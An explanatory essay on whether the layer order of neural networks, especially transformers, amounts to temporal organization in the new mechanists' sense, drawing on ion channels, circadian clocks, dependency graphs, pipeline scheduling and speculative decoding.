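# Temporal organization in mechanisms, and whether a neural network's depth supplies it

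## The question and the two sequences inside a language model

The new mechanists, a school in the philosophy of science, hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, which is the organized set of parts and activities responsible for it. This organization is partly spatial (where the parts are) and partly temporal (the order, rate and duration of their activities). The idea developed around biology, and researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, seeks the same kind of explanation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) adopts the neuroscientists' list of what such an explanation contains,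 which includes temporal organization. That leaves open what the temporal organization of a network would be.

In biology the answer is usually clear. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes how a nerve cell loses its negative charge. At rest, the inside of the cell sits at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. A change in voltage spreads along the cell and repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the membrane. This part turns and opens a channel, and sodium ions flow into the cell until the voltage peaks at about +50 millivolts. The channel opens before the ions flow in the everyday sense of "before", and one could time both events with a fast enough instrument.

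A neural network can be described as a mathematical function made up of layers. A computer works through the layers in order, so people say that layer 5 comes before layer 20. But a function can have an order without having any timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the example f(x, y) = x² + y, which one can evaluate by squaring x and then adding y. The addition depends on the square, but the formula doesn't specify how long squaring takes or whether anyone ever does it. "Layer 5 comes before layer 20" may describe an order in time, as "the channel opens before the ions flow" does, or it may mean only that layer 20 depends on results from layer 5, as line 20 of a proof may depend on line 5.

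Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a "giant composite function" and still have no explanation of what it does in a particular case. Explaining that requires the causal pathways from input to output, and so some account of what happens in between.

### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then reads the current vector, computes an update from it and adds the update on:

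$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + g_l\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

Here h^(l) is the state that enters layer l, and g_l is the update that layer l computes. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, and the network's depth is the number of layers. In Pythia-410M, a small public model, the state has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the final state to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

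The running state is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It is the original vector plus every update so far, and the layers pass information to one another through it. The sum keeps everything added to it unless a later layer cancels an earlier update by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a network do this.

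Layer 20 therefore never reads layer 5's update by itself, only the total that includes it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) treats this as a limitation and develops a newer design in which a layer can pick out the outputs of individual earlier layers. The equation above does not fit such a model exactly, but the upward order still holds because a layer can pick out only outputs that already exist.

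The update g_l has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) sets the two out in sequence; with i for the token position, and MLP for the feedforward network, they are

$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

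The subscript 1:i, which the simpler equation leaves out, means that attention at position i draws only on positions 1 through i of the text. A single layer also has some internal order, because the feedforward network depends on the result of attention. But attention consists of several units called heads, and those within a layer run in parallel.

### From one token to the next

A forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives the usual rule that each prediction depends only on earlier tokens.

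Because of that rule, new tokens cannot alter the states at old positions, so the program does not need to compute those states again. Instead, it stores two vectors for each old position at each layer in the key-value cache: a key, which attention uses to determine how relevant the position is, and a value, which carries the content that attention moves. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) explains that the cache's purpose is to avoid repeating work. Without it, the model would perform the same computation far more slowly.

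A language model therefore has two sequences, one up through the layers and one along the text. The grid below shows both for an imaginary three-layer model that receives the prompt "The channel" and then generates "opens" and "and". Layers go up and token positions go across. The number in each cell is the earliest round in which a computer could finish that cell, if it did everything it could in parallel and each layer took one round.

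| | Position 1: "The" (prompt) | Position 2: "channel" (prompt) | Position 3: "opens" (generated) | Position 4: "and" (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The number always rises up a column. It stays the same across a row within the prompt and jumps once generation starts. Both prompt tokens exist from the outset, so the model can process them in parallel, even though one comes before the other in the text. "Opens" does not exist until the top layer at position 2 has finished its computation. The order of words in a text therefore matches the order in which a model processes them only when the model generates the text itself. The grid shows two ordered dimensions, but Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, accordingly count three in a transformer: the layers, the positions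 in the input, and the steps of autoregressive generation.

Within the grid, information moves upward and to the right, and only the generated tokens carry it back down. Mozer and colleagues discuss a story in which a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". An experiment by Lepori and colleagues on the model Gemma2-9B found that the state at such an ambiguous word stays ambiguous in the lower layers and settles on one meaning only deep in the network. Suppose it settles on the river bank at layer 6. At every later token, layers 1 to 5 cannot use that result, because attention in those layers reaches only the lower, undecided states. Mozer and colleagues attribute a mistake by a 2025 model to this. The model had just given advice about riverside footwear, but when asked whether the man would find a cash machine at this bank, it replied that he very likely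 would.

Information from the higher layers can return to the bottom layer only through the generated token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that this path is narrow. The top layer's state holds a thousand numbers or more, while one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits. Still, the token then passes through all the layers, so a model can work further on a partial result by writing it out before it answers. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. The computation's serial length, which is the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, therefore grows with the amount of text.

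Wang and colleagues' model feeds the top layer's whole state back to the bottom along with the new token, which is a form of recurrence. A recurrent network carries a state from each step to the next by a rule s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the input that arrives at step t. The steps are designed to stand for moments in a sequence. One can unroll such a network by copying it once for every time step and stacking the copies. The result looks like an ordinary deep network, except that all of its layers share the same weights. In this stack, layer 5 does stand for an earlier moment than layer 20.

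So a stack of layers can represent a process in time, but that doesn't mean every stack does. The layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights and don't come from unrolling a recurrent network.

### Four possible verdicts

Does depth, then, give a network temporal organization in the mechanists' sense? There are four answers worth taking seriously.

1. It does. Each layer works on what the earlier layers have left in the residual stream, and an ordered series of activities is all that temporal organization takes. Much interpretability research proceeds as if this were so. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the field's informal working assumptions that successive layers transform and combine features, the internal variables that a network encodes.
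2. It does, but only when the network runs on hardware. The function on paper has no dates in it. A chip that computes layer 5 and then layer 20 does so at particular moments, and it is the chip's activity that has temporal organization.
3. It does, but only if training has made the layers depend on one another. A network whose layers ignored each other's work would have an order of execution and nothing more.
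4. It does not. Order is one item on the mechanists' list, and a network's layers come without the other two, rate and duration.

The condition about training is easiest to see when the state is a single number, such as 3. Suppose layer 1 adds 4 to the state and layer 2 adds 1. The result is 8 in either order. Now suppose layer 2 instead adds the square of the state it receives. In the original order, 3 becomes 7 and then 56, while in the reverse order, 3 becomes 12 and then 16. Both networks have a depth of two, but only in the second does one layer's update depend on what the other has done. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, draw the same distinction for real models. They argue that the number of layers only limits how much sequential computation a model can perform, and that training determines how much it does perform. If they are right, we cannot determine a network's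 temporal organization from its architecture alone.

The objection about rate and duration goes back at least to the 1990s, when Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that computer-style models of the mind are incomplete because they list steps but leave out how long the steps take, whereas real cognition unfolds in real time. Weiskopf (2004) defends the models in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, drawing on the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn to reply that any particular act of dividing 256 by 16 takes a definite time, but dividing 256 by 16, as a kind of process, does not. Brains and silicon chips can perform the same division at very different speeds, so the duration is a property of whatever does the dividing.

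The same goes for layers, since a faster chip runs each one in less time without changing the output. But this defense is awkward for anyone who wants depth itself to count as temporal organization, because it makes duration a matter of hardware. It may well show that a model without timings can be good psychology, but not that such a model has everything the mechanists ask for. If anything, it favors the view that only a running network has temporal organization.

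Some of the four answers are compatible. Someone could hold that depth counts as temporal organization only with both hardware and the right sort of training. This report first covers what the mechanists require, because the complaint about rate and duration has force only if a mechanism needs them. It then covers the difference between dependency order and clock time, because the appeal to hardware depends on it. Assessing the condition about training requires experiments on what happens when researchers shuffle a network's layers and how much the later layers build on the earlier ones. Even strictly ordered layers might not form distinct stages, so it also matters whether the layers divide the work into stages or merely sample a continuous process, and whether depth lines up with time in the visual cortex, where processing undoubtedly unfolds in time. Text generation comes after that because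 it raises further questions about how many serial steps a chain of thought adds, whether a generated answer is one run of a mechanism or hundreds, and what ends a run.

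## What new mechanists require of a mechanism's temporal organization

New mechanists disagree about how much temporal organization a mechanism needs, and the best-known definition is the strictest. Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or ...". Entities are the parts, such as proteins and ions, and activities are what the parts do to produce change, such as binding, turning or flowing. A mechanism needs both, because a list of parts and their successive states leaves out what turns one state into the next.

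Machamer and colleagues state the requirement about time in a single sentence: the activities "must have a temporal order, rate, and duration". They do little to defend rate and duration, which a network's layers seem to lack. Their next example is about space (two neurons must lie close together for a chemical to diffuse between them), and their long description of the sodium channel includes voltages but no times.

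Rate and duration matter to some extent in the new mechanists' account because they help determine which activity is which. A slow leak and a sudden burst, for example, are different activities that might involve the same ions and the same pore. Still, an explanation of an ion channel seems acceptable without the times, since the channel has rates and durations whether or not anyone writes them down. Leaving timing out of a description of a neural network may not be harmless in the same way, because a mathematical function has no rates or durations.

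### The sodium channel in detail

The set-up conditions for the channel include the voltage change that spreads toward it and conditions that were already in place: the corkscrew-shaped voltage gate with its evenly spaced positive charges, the hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein known as the pore lining, the different concentrations of sodium inside and outside the cell, the temperature and the acidity. In the intermediate activities, the gate turns, the protein bends and moves the hairpins into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium, and sodium flows in. The termination conditions are a higher concentration of sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage.

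Most of this set-up is standing structure, which is why Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output". The pore lining is part of the mechanism and doesn't enter it from outside. Nothing comes out at the end either, because the sodium ions have only moved into the cell. In a language model, the standing structure is the trained weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they belong to the set-up as much as the prompt does. Later mechanists use the words "input" and "output" more freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) diagrams a mechanism as a process in time that runs from inputs to outputs.

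The set-up is also an idealization. Earlier processes built the channel and produced the difference in sodium concentration, but biologists treat the result as a static starting point. Training is likewise a long process, but an account of one forward pass can take the finished weights as given. This also separates two senses of "dynamics". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the word refers to how the weights change during training, which is part of the set-up's history, rather than to what happens between layer 1 and layer 24.

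The stages between set-up and termination need not form a single line. Machamer and colleagues allow for forks, joins and cycles, although their own example has none. A transformer needs this allowance because the parallel attention heads in a layer all read the same state (a fork) and then combine their results (a join). An activity must come after the ones it builds on, but parallel activities can be left unordered.

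Even the division into stages may be a convenience. Machamer and colleagues number the steps by which the channel opens, but add that the process is really continuous. As the voltage change spreads, it pushes the charges further outward, and the gate turns as they move. The biologist decides where one step ends and the next begins. A neural network's layers, by contrast, are already separate because engineers built them that way. However, a boundary in the code doesn't show that the computation divides at the same place.

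### What connects one stage to the next

Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to have productive continuity, meaning that each stage gives rise to the next, with no gaps. This rules out sequences that happen in a dependable order without one stage producing the next. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a barometer that falls before a storm. The fall can be used to predict the storm, but it doesn't help cause it. If A → B → C represents a mechanism, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow whose activity nobody can specify leaves a gap in the explanation.

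Continuity is trivial for a network's arithmetic, since anyone who has the weights can compute each state exactly from the one before. It is much harder to establish for the activities that interpretability researchers describe. Machamer and colleagues consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only through inputs, outputs and changes of state. They want to know which activities produce the changes, in terms that researchers in the relevant field find intelligible. The level of detail this requires differs between fields. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds and don't go down to quantum mechanics. An engineer might be content with "multiply the state by this matrix", while an interpretability researcher wants to know what the multiplication achieves.

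Scientists partly choose where a mechanism begins and ends. Machamer and colleagues describe the end as a privileged state, such as equilibrium or a finished product. It may be privileged because it is what the scientist set out to explain, or because it completes what scientists regard as a single process. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, gives DNA copying as an example with natural limits, since it starts with one double helix and ends with two. In an ongoing or cyclic series, however, scientists may choose the start and end only because they are convenient for study.

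Darden also says that a stopped clock is still a machine but not a mechanism, because mechanisms are active. By that standard, a model sitting unused on a disk is not a mechanism, and only a running model could be one. A running model has rates and durations, which favors the view that temporal organization belongs to the network on its hardware.

### How much time the rival definitions require

Other philosophers say much less about time when they define mechanisms. Stuart Glennan, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005, in *Explanation*), and Woodward (2002, in *What Is a Mechanism?*) gave some of the best-known alternative definitions. Glennan and others later proposed a "minimal mechanism" to capture what the definitions have in common. The table paraphrases each definition.

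| Definition | What makes something a mechanism | What it requires about time |
|---|---|---|
| Machamer and colleagues | Entities and activities that together produce regular changes from a start to an end | Order, rate, duration, a start and an end |
| Glennan, 1996 and 2002 | A complex system whose interacting parts produce a behavior, according to causal laws (1996) or to generalizations about how one change leads to another (2002) | Nothing explicit |
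| Bechtel and Abrahamsen | A structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization | Coordination, which they call "orchestrated functioning" |
| Woodward | Parts whose behavior follows generalizations that hold up under intervention, and which one can in principle change independently | Nothing explicit |
| Minimal mechanism | Parts whose activities and interactions have an organization that is responsible for a phenomenon | Nothing explicit, though the organization may be temporal |

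A network fits Woodward's definition well. A researcher can overwrite one layer's weights without changing any other layer's, and each layer still turns one state into the next by the same rule when someone alters the state it receives. The definition concerns what would happen to the result if someone changed a part, and one can answer that for a network without mentioning how long anything takes.

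The minimal definition, which mechanists have adopted most widely, omits regularity, to allow for mechanisms that work only once. It also omits rate and duration, but philosophers still include these when they explain organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists temporal organization, including rate and duration, as one of several kinds, along with spatial, causal and hierarchical organization. Rate and duration thus now describe one way a mechanism can be organized, rather than defining what a mechanism is. A network without them could still be a mechanism, though its organization might be causal, and temporal only in a thin sense.

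Computer scientists who borrow these definitions tend to choose the ones that require less. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, adopts the definition by Bechtel and Abrahamsen. Williams and colleagues use a version close to the minimal one, in which the entities and activities produce or maintain a phenomenon. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), which is about automated scientific discovery, does cite Machamer and colleagues, but its working definition reduces a mechanism to a pair:

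$$m \triangleq (\mathcal{V}, f)$$

Here 𝒱 stands for the entities and their properties, and f for the activities through which the entities change. The pair specifies no start, end or rate. Almost any computation fits it, including a whole forward pass treated as a single step. A network therefore easily qualifies as a mechanism in this sense, but qualifying is no evidence about its temporal organization.

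### Cycles, clocks and the case for rates

An influential definition includes rate and duration, but a criticism of that definition gives a better reason to care about them. In *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, Bechtel (2011) objects to the definition's phrase about start and finish because it imposes a sequence on the activities. Biologists often picture a mechanism as a sequence and mentally rehearse it from beginning to end. This works for a first sketch of how a cell makes a protein, but Bechtel argues that it fails for much of what keeps organisms alive.

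Cycles complicate this account because a later activity can alter an earlier one, so a part may behave differently each time its turn comes. One can then no longer work out what the whole will do by stepping through the parts. Many biological cycles also sustain themselves without an outside trigger, so they have no obvious start. Machamer and colleagues mention cycles only in passing, as if a cycle were a sequence whose last step leads back to its first.

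The circadian clock, which keeps an organism on a rhythm of about 24 hours, is Bechtel's main example. In the fruit fly, cells copy a gene called *per* into messenger RNA and use that to build a protein, PER. The protein moves into the nucleus and suppresses the copying of its own gene. As the protein breaks down, copying picks up again. To find out whether such a loop could keep a daily rhythm going, the biologist Albert Goldbeter wrote it as five differential equations in 1995. The first tracks M, the amount of messenger RNA:

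$$\frac{dM}{dt} = v_s\,\frac{K_I^{\,n}}{K_I^{\,n} + P_N^{\,n}} \;-\; v_m\,\frac{M}{K_m + M}$$

The first term is the rate of copying, which has a maximum of v_s and falls as P_N, the amount of PER in the nucleus, rises. K_I is the amount of nuclear PER that halves this rate, and n controls how sharply the rate drops. The second term is the rate at which the RNA breaks down, which has a maximum of v_m. Goldbeter simulated the equations with biologically plausible values. The RNA and the protein rose and fell indefinitely, with a fixed lag between them, and returned to the same rhythm after a disturbance.

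The sequence of gene, RNA, protein and back to gene is the same whether the loop oscillates or settles to a steady level. Which of these happens depends on how fast each step goes and how strongly it responds to the others, so an explanation of the loop's behavior has to include the rates as well as the order of the steps.

This suggests a test of whether rate belongs to a mechanism or only to whatever carries it out, which is to change the rates and see whether the phenomenon changes. If every rate in Goldbeter's model is halved, the fly's daily cycle takes twice as long. If only one is halved, the rhythm may change or stop. The clock's rates therefore affect the phenomenon. Halving the speed of a chip makes the network running on it give the same answer later, so rates usually don't affect the phenomenon if the phenomenon is which answer the network gives. The same is often true of a single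 transistor, because exactly how it switches from off to on makes no difference to the computation as long as it switches in time for the next step.

Bechtel's criticism does not count against networks as mechanisms. If anything, they fit the sequential picture better than organisms do. Bechtel compares that picture to Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck, which could drink, eat and excrete, but only after someone had set the weights that powered it. A forward pass is more like the duck than like a living cell, because a program has to start it and, within the pass, no later layer changes what an earlier one has done.

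It is less clear how much the mechanists' account must change to accommodate cycles. On a conservative view, it need not change at all. Differential equations describe when and how fast a mechanism's activities occur, and they explain only insofar as their terms correspond to real parts and activities. A model like Goldbeter's is then an ordinary mechanistic explanation that includes timing. Bechtel agrees that the equations describe particular parts and are not general laws, but he considers their use a real extension of the account, which he calls dynamic mechanistic explanation. Experiments identify the parts and what they do, and a computational model shows how they behave together over time. In a later paper, Bechtel acknowledges serious tensions between the two approaches. On either view, rates are part of the explanation wherever the phenomenon depends on them.

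Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, regard feedback loops as only a small revision of the original picture, because the parts and their connections stay the same. They are more interested in mechanisms whose organization changes while they run. In the circadian clock of cyanobacteria, for example, which protein acts on which depends on the time of day. The protein KaiA attaches to another, KaiC, and helps it take on phosphate groups. When a third protein, KaiB, attaches to KaiC, KaiA moves to KaiB, and the pair then help KaiC shed the phosphates.

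A transformer's organization is partly fixed and partly variable. Its layers run in the same order for every text, but attention recomputes for each text how much each position draws on earlier ones.

Levy and Bechtel also doubt that mechanisms have sharp limits in time. In textbooks, a nerve impulse is over once the cell returns to its resting voltage. But a single impulse can affect the cell's readiness to fire for minutes, during which the cell may fire many more times. Researchers ignore these lingering effects because they need to stop somewhere. An endpoint can therefore be reasonable without being a sharp break in nature. This caution also applies when a program stops a network's computation at a precise operation.

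### Rabiza's image network

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies the scheme of Machamer and colleagues to a convolutional neural network, a type often used to recognize images. The set-up conditions include initializing the model's parameters, after which the network receives an image. The intermediate activities are convolution, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to particular patterns; activation, which sets negative results to zero; and pooling, which merges the results from groups of neighboring units. The termination condition is the output of the softmax function, which turns the network's final scores into a probability for each category, such as "cat" or "dog".

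The best evidence that these activities build on one another comes from a case that Rabiza takes from OpenAI. Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, an image network. They traced the connections back through the first five convolutional layers and found a progression from simple edge-like filters to rough lines, then to lines and early curves, and finally to full curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce this progression, and the artificial curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This comes much closer to productive continuity than a list of operations would, because the researchers understood the steps well enough to rebuild them. But the case covers only one circuit in one network, and a circuit for curves may be unusually tidy.

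Rabiza considers an objection to calling neural networks mechanisms. A complete mechanistic explanation must specify every relevant part and operation. But a neural network is usually an abstract specification, which computers simulate by multiplying matrices. Few computers have a physical part for each unit in the network, so the description of the network leaves out the parts that carry out the computation.

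One answer is that the description is a *mechanism sketch*. It specifies what the parts must do and deliberately omits what they consist of, since many kinds of hardware could do the same job. Darden uses "sketch" for a description whose unidentified components are to be filled in as research goes on. Rabiza allows the gaps to stay open indefinitely because researchers don't need to fill them.

Rabiza's other answer relies on the function of computing systems, which is to compute. One can explain how a system computes even if nobody ever builds it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives the example of a Turing machine, which reads and writes letters on a tape, moving one square at a time. Its parts and their organization explain what it computes, though it exists only as a mathematical definition. It relates to a real computer roughly as a triangle in geometry relates to a triangular object.

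Both answers reasonably defend the search for parts and functions, but neither accounts for all of temporal organization. The Turing machine moves from one square to the next in order, but there is no fact about how long a move takes. A sketch that omits the hardware also omits the timing. Rabiza admits that the approach typically misses what happens when software and hardware interact in real time.

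Rabiza also notes that hardware can matter, for example when a self-driving car's processor is inadequate for image recognition. Suppose the car recognizes a pedestrian correctly, but two seconds too late. The mechanism worked if the phenomenon to be explained is correct recognition, but it failed by taking too long if the phenomenon is stopping in time. Whether a network meets a requirement about duration therefore can depend on which phenomenon one set out to explain.

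The mapping is hasty in several places. Rabiza describes activities as temporal producers of change, with rate and duration among their characteristics, but gives neither for convolution or pooling. Rabiza also treats an arrangement of layers as a sequence in time without arguing that the two are the same. "Initializing" is ambiguous, since it normally refers to the starting values a network receives before training, while the set-up for recognizing an image has to include the *trained* weights. And convolution, activation and pooling are kinds of operation that recur many times in a deep network, so their names don't show where one stage of the work ends and another begins.

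### Five criteria for a network's layers

No single definition is enough to judge whether depth gives a network temporal organization. The criteria below combine what mechanists require with the questions that remain open when those requirements are applied to networks.

1. **Order.** Some activities must come before others, and the order must make a difference to the phenomenon. Parallel activities need no order among themselves. If one could rearrange the layers freely and get the same result, they would be more like the grains in a sandpile, which the philosopher William Wimsatt calls an aggregate.

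2. **Productive continuity.** Each stage must help to bring about the next through an activity that someone can describe. A layer can fail here even though its position in the order is fixed, if the later layers make no use of what it adds. Being able to compute the next state is not enough either, because that is true of every network, including one with random weights.

3. **Non-arbitrary stages.** The boundaries between stages must correspond to some change in the work. This is stricter than Machamer and colleagues, who are happy to divide a continuous process for convenience. The stricter standard is appropriate because the claim at issue is that the *layers* are the stages. If the boundaries could fall anywhere, a network could still have temporal organization, but its number of layers would reveal little about it.

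4. **Rate and duration.** In the weak form of this criterion, the activities must take some amount of time. Any running computer meets it, and no mathematical function does. In the strong form, the amount of time must affect the phenomenon, as it does in the circadian clock. A network that classifies photographs overnight would fail the strong form, while one that steers a car might meet it. Tim van Gelder's complaint that computational models leave out real time needs the strong form if it is to be more than a reminder that computers are physical.

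5. **Start and end.** There must be a set-up state, including the standing structure, and an endpoint that someone has a reason to privilege. Convenience can be part of the reason, as it is in biology. But "the program stops here" is a weak reason by itself, because a program can stop in the middle of a task. For a model that writes a long answer, it also remains open whether the relevant end comes after each token or after the whole text.

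## Telling the order of dependence from clock time

"Layer 5 comes before layer 20" can describe an order of dependence or an order in time, and a standard procedure in computer science separates the two. The first step is to draw the computation as a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow from each result to every operation that uses it. The arrows show which results depend on which others, and following them reveals the longest chain. None of this requires a running computer. The second step is to examine how a particular machine did the work and what that adds.

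The arrows put the computations in a partial order, so some pairs have a fixed order and others have none. (Socks have to go on before shoes, but a hat can go on at any point.) A schedule gives each computation a processor and a starting time, and is valid if no computation starts before its inputs exist. The serial length is the number of computations in the longest chain.

### Twelve computations and five schedules

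If the user supplies all four tokens, "The channel opens and", to the same imaginary three-layer model and the model generates nothing, it performs 12 layer computations, one for each layer at each position. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so layer 2 at position 3 depends on layer 1's results at positions 1, 2 and 3. The longest chain of dependent computations has three steps, one per layer.

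The arrows fix the order of only 30 of the 66 pairs that the 12 computations form. Layer 3 at position 4 must come after eight other computations. But neither layer 3 at position 1 nor layer 1 at position 4 depends on the other, so a computer can do either one first. The table shows when three of the 12 computations happen under five valid schedules, assuming each computation takes one processor one round.

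| Schedule | Processors | Layer 1, position 4 | Layer 3, position 1 | Layer 3, position 4 (the last to finish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions together, layer by layer | 4 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 3 |
| One computation at a time, layer by layer | 1 | Round 4 | Round 9 | Round 12 |
| One computation at a time, token by token | 1 | Round 10 | Round 3 | Round 12 |
| One processor for each layer, staggered | 3 | Round 4 | Round 3 | Round 6 |
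| Any processor for any layer | 3 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |

All five schedules give the same output. In two of them, the computer runs the top layer on the first token before it runs the bottom layer on the last token. So layer 1 reliably runs before layer 3 only for computations on the same chain.

The graph limits the clock time without fixing it. With W computations in total, a serial length of S and P processors, the number of rounds R satisfies

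$$R \ge \max\left(S, \frac{W}{P}\right)$$

Here W is 12 and S is 3. One processor needs 12 rounds, four processors can finish in three, and a thousand would still need three. Three processors need four rounds if each can run every layer, but six if each stores the weights of only one layer. The two extra rounds come from where the weights are stored, since the graph is the same in both cases.

### What counts as a step

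Layers are a convenient unit, but another unit could give a different serial length. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether a step that only rescales the state should count as a layer, and whether attention should count as deeper than a simple linear layer. They count elementary operations instead, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A sum of four numbers then takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. A sum of n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

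Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps (a multiplication and an activation), the second takes four (a multiplication, two rounds of adding and an activation), and the output takes three (a multiplication and two rounds of adding). The network therefore takes nine steps, though most people would call it two or three layers deep. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, or 4,490 at the model's maximum text length.

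These figures are upper bounds, because some other arrangement of the operations might compute the same function in fewer steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the depth of a function f by its shallowest circuit:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\,\max_{P \in C}\,\mathrm{Length}(P)$$

C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes f, and P is a path through it. The size limit excludes a lookup table that stores the answer to every possible input. Such a table would have a depth set by the size of the input, however many steps the original network took. (The limit matters little for current transformers, whose inputs are much larger than their depth.) So the relation between input and output doesn't determine the number of steps between them. Mechanists should accept this, since they would regard a lookup table as a different mechanism.

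Defining order by dependence raises the problem of when two runs are runs of the same computation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a sensible answer in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A circuit may add numbers in a different order or round them differently, as long as the model's outputs don't materially change, but a shallower network that only matches the original's test scores is a different computation. Their measure of depth counts the steps between points where the model produces readable text. Unlike a duration, it can be calculated before training begins. OpenAI's chief scientist recently said that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth, which gives outsiders some information about the models but none about how quickly they run.

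### How servers rearrange the work

Commercial servers usually run several users' requests through a layer together, a practice called batching, because it makes better use of the chip. A request may have to wait for others to join it, and the model's graph doesn't show this wait. Servers also break long prompts into chunks. As *QUOKA* (2026) explains, this works because processing each chunk requires only that chunk and the ones before it, and it lets a server alternate between reading one user's prompt and writing another user's reply. The chip may therefore process other users' requests between two steps of one user's computation.

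In pipeline parallelism, each processor holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next processor. *TeraPipe* (2021) does this within a single text during training. While one group of layers works on a chunk of the text, the group above works on the previous chunk and the group below works on the next one. This is the staggered schedule in the table. *RServe* (2025) contrasts the staggered schedule with a plain one, in which a chunk can't start until the previous chunk has passed through all the layers. With three processors and four one-token chunks, the plain schedule takes 12 rounds and the staggered schedule takes 6.

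Even the staggered schedule leaves processors idle. Three processors have 18 slots in six rounds but use only 12. Engineers call the idle slots bubbles. Real pipelines also have bubbles because later chunks take longer, since attention has more earlier text to cover. In *VPP*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the idle share from 6.4% to 0.1% on a workload of 512,000-token prompts for the model DeepSeek-V3.1. They changed which processors handle which layers, and when, but the layers still needed the same inputs.

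Speculative decoding rearranges the work of generating text. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in one forward pass. Suppose the prompt is "The channel" and the small model guesses "opens and". Without the guess, the three-layer model needed nine rounds to process all four positions. With the guess, it can process them in three rounds, plus the time the small model takes. If the large model would have written "closes" instead, the program throws away the work from that point on. (When the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a rule for accepting and rejecting guesses keeps those probabilities unchanged.)

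The dependence still holds here, even though the large model starts on position 3 before it has chosen the word for that position. The program checks the guess afterwards and keeps the work on position 3 only if the large model's own output at position 2 agrees with the guess.

### Guessing every layer at once

One can treat the layers of a network in the same way. Song, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving*, write a forward pass as a set of equations, one for each layer. With u for the input and s_t for the state after layer t, the equations are

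$$s_t = h_t(u, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

In Jacobi iteration, the computer starts by guessing every state. It then recomputes all of them in parallel from the previous round's guesses, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

In the earlier example, layer 1 adds 4 to an input of 3, and layer 2 adds the square of the state it receives. If we add a third layer that adds 1, computing the layers in the usual order gives the states 7, 56 and 57. Jacobi iteration from a guess of all zeros goes as follows.

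| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 7 | 56 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 56 | 57 |

Layer 1's output is correct after one round because it depends only on the network's input. Layer 2 then has a correct input, so its output is correct after two rounds, and layer 3's is correct after three. Song and colleagues prove that a network with T layers needs at most T rounds, whatever the starting guess. In this example the method saves no time, and the computer does nine layer computations instead of three.

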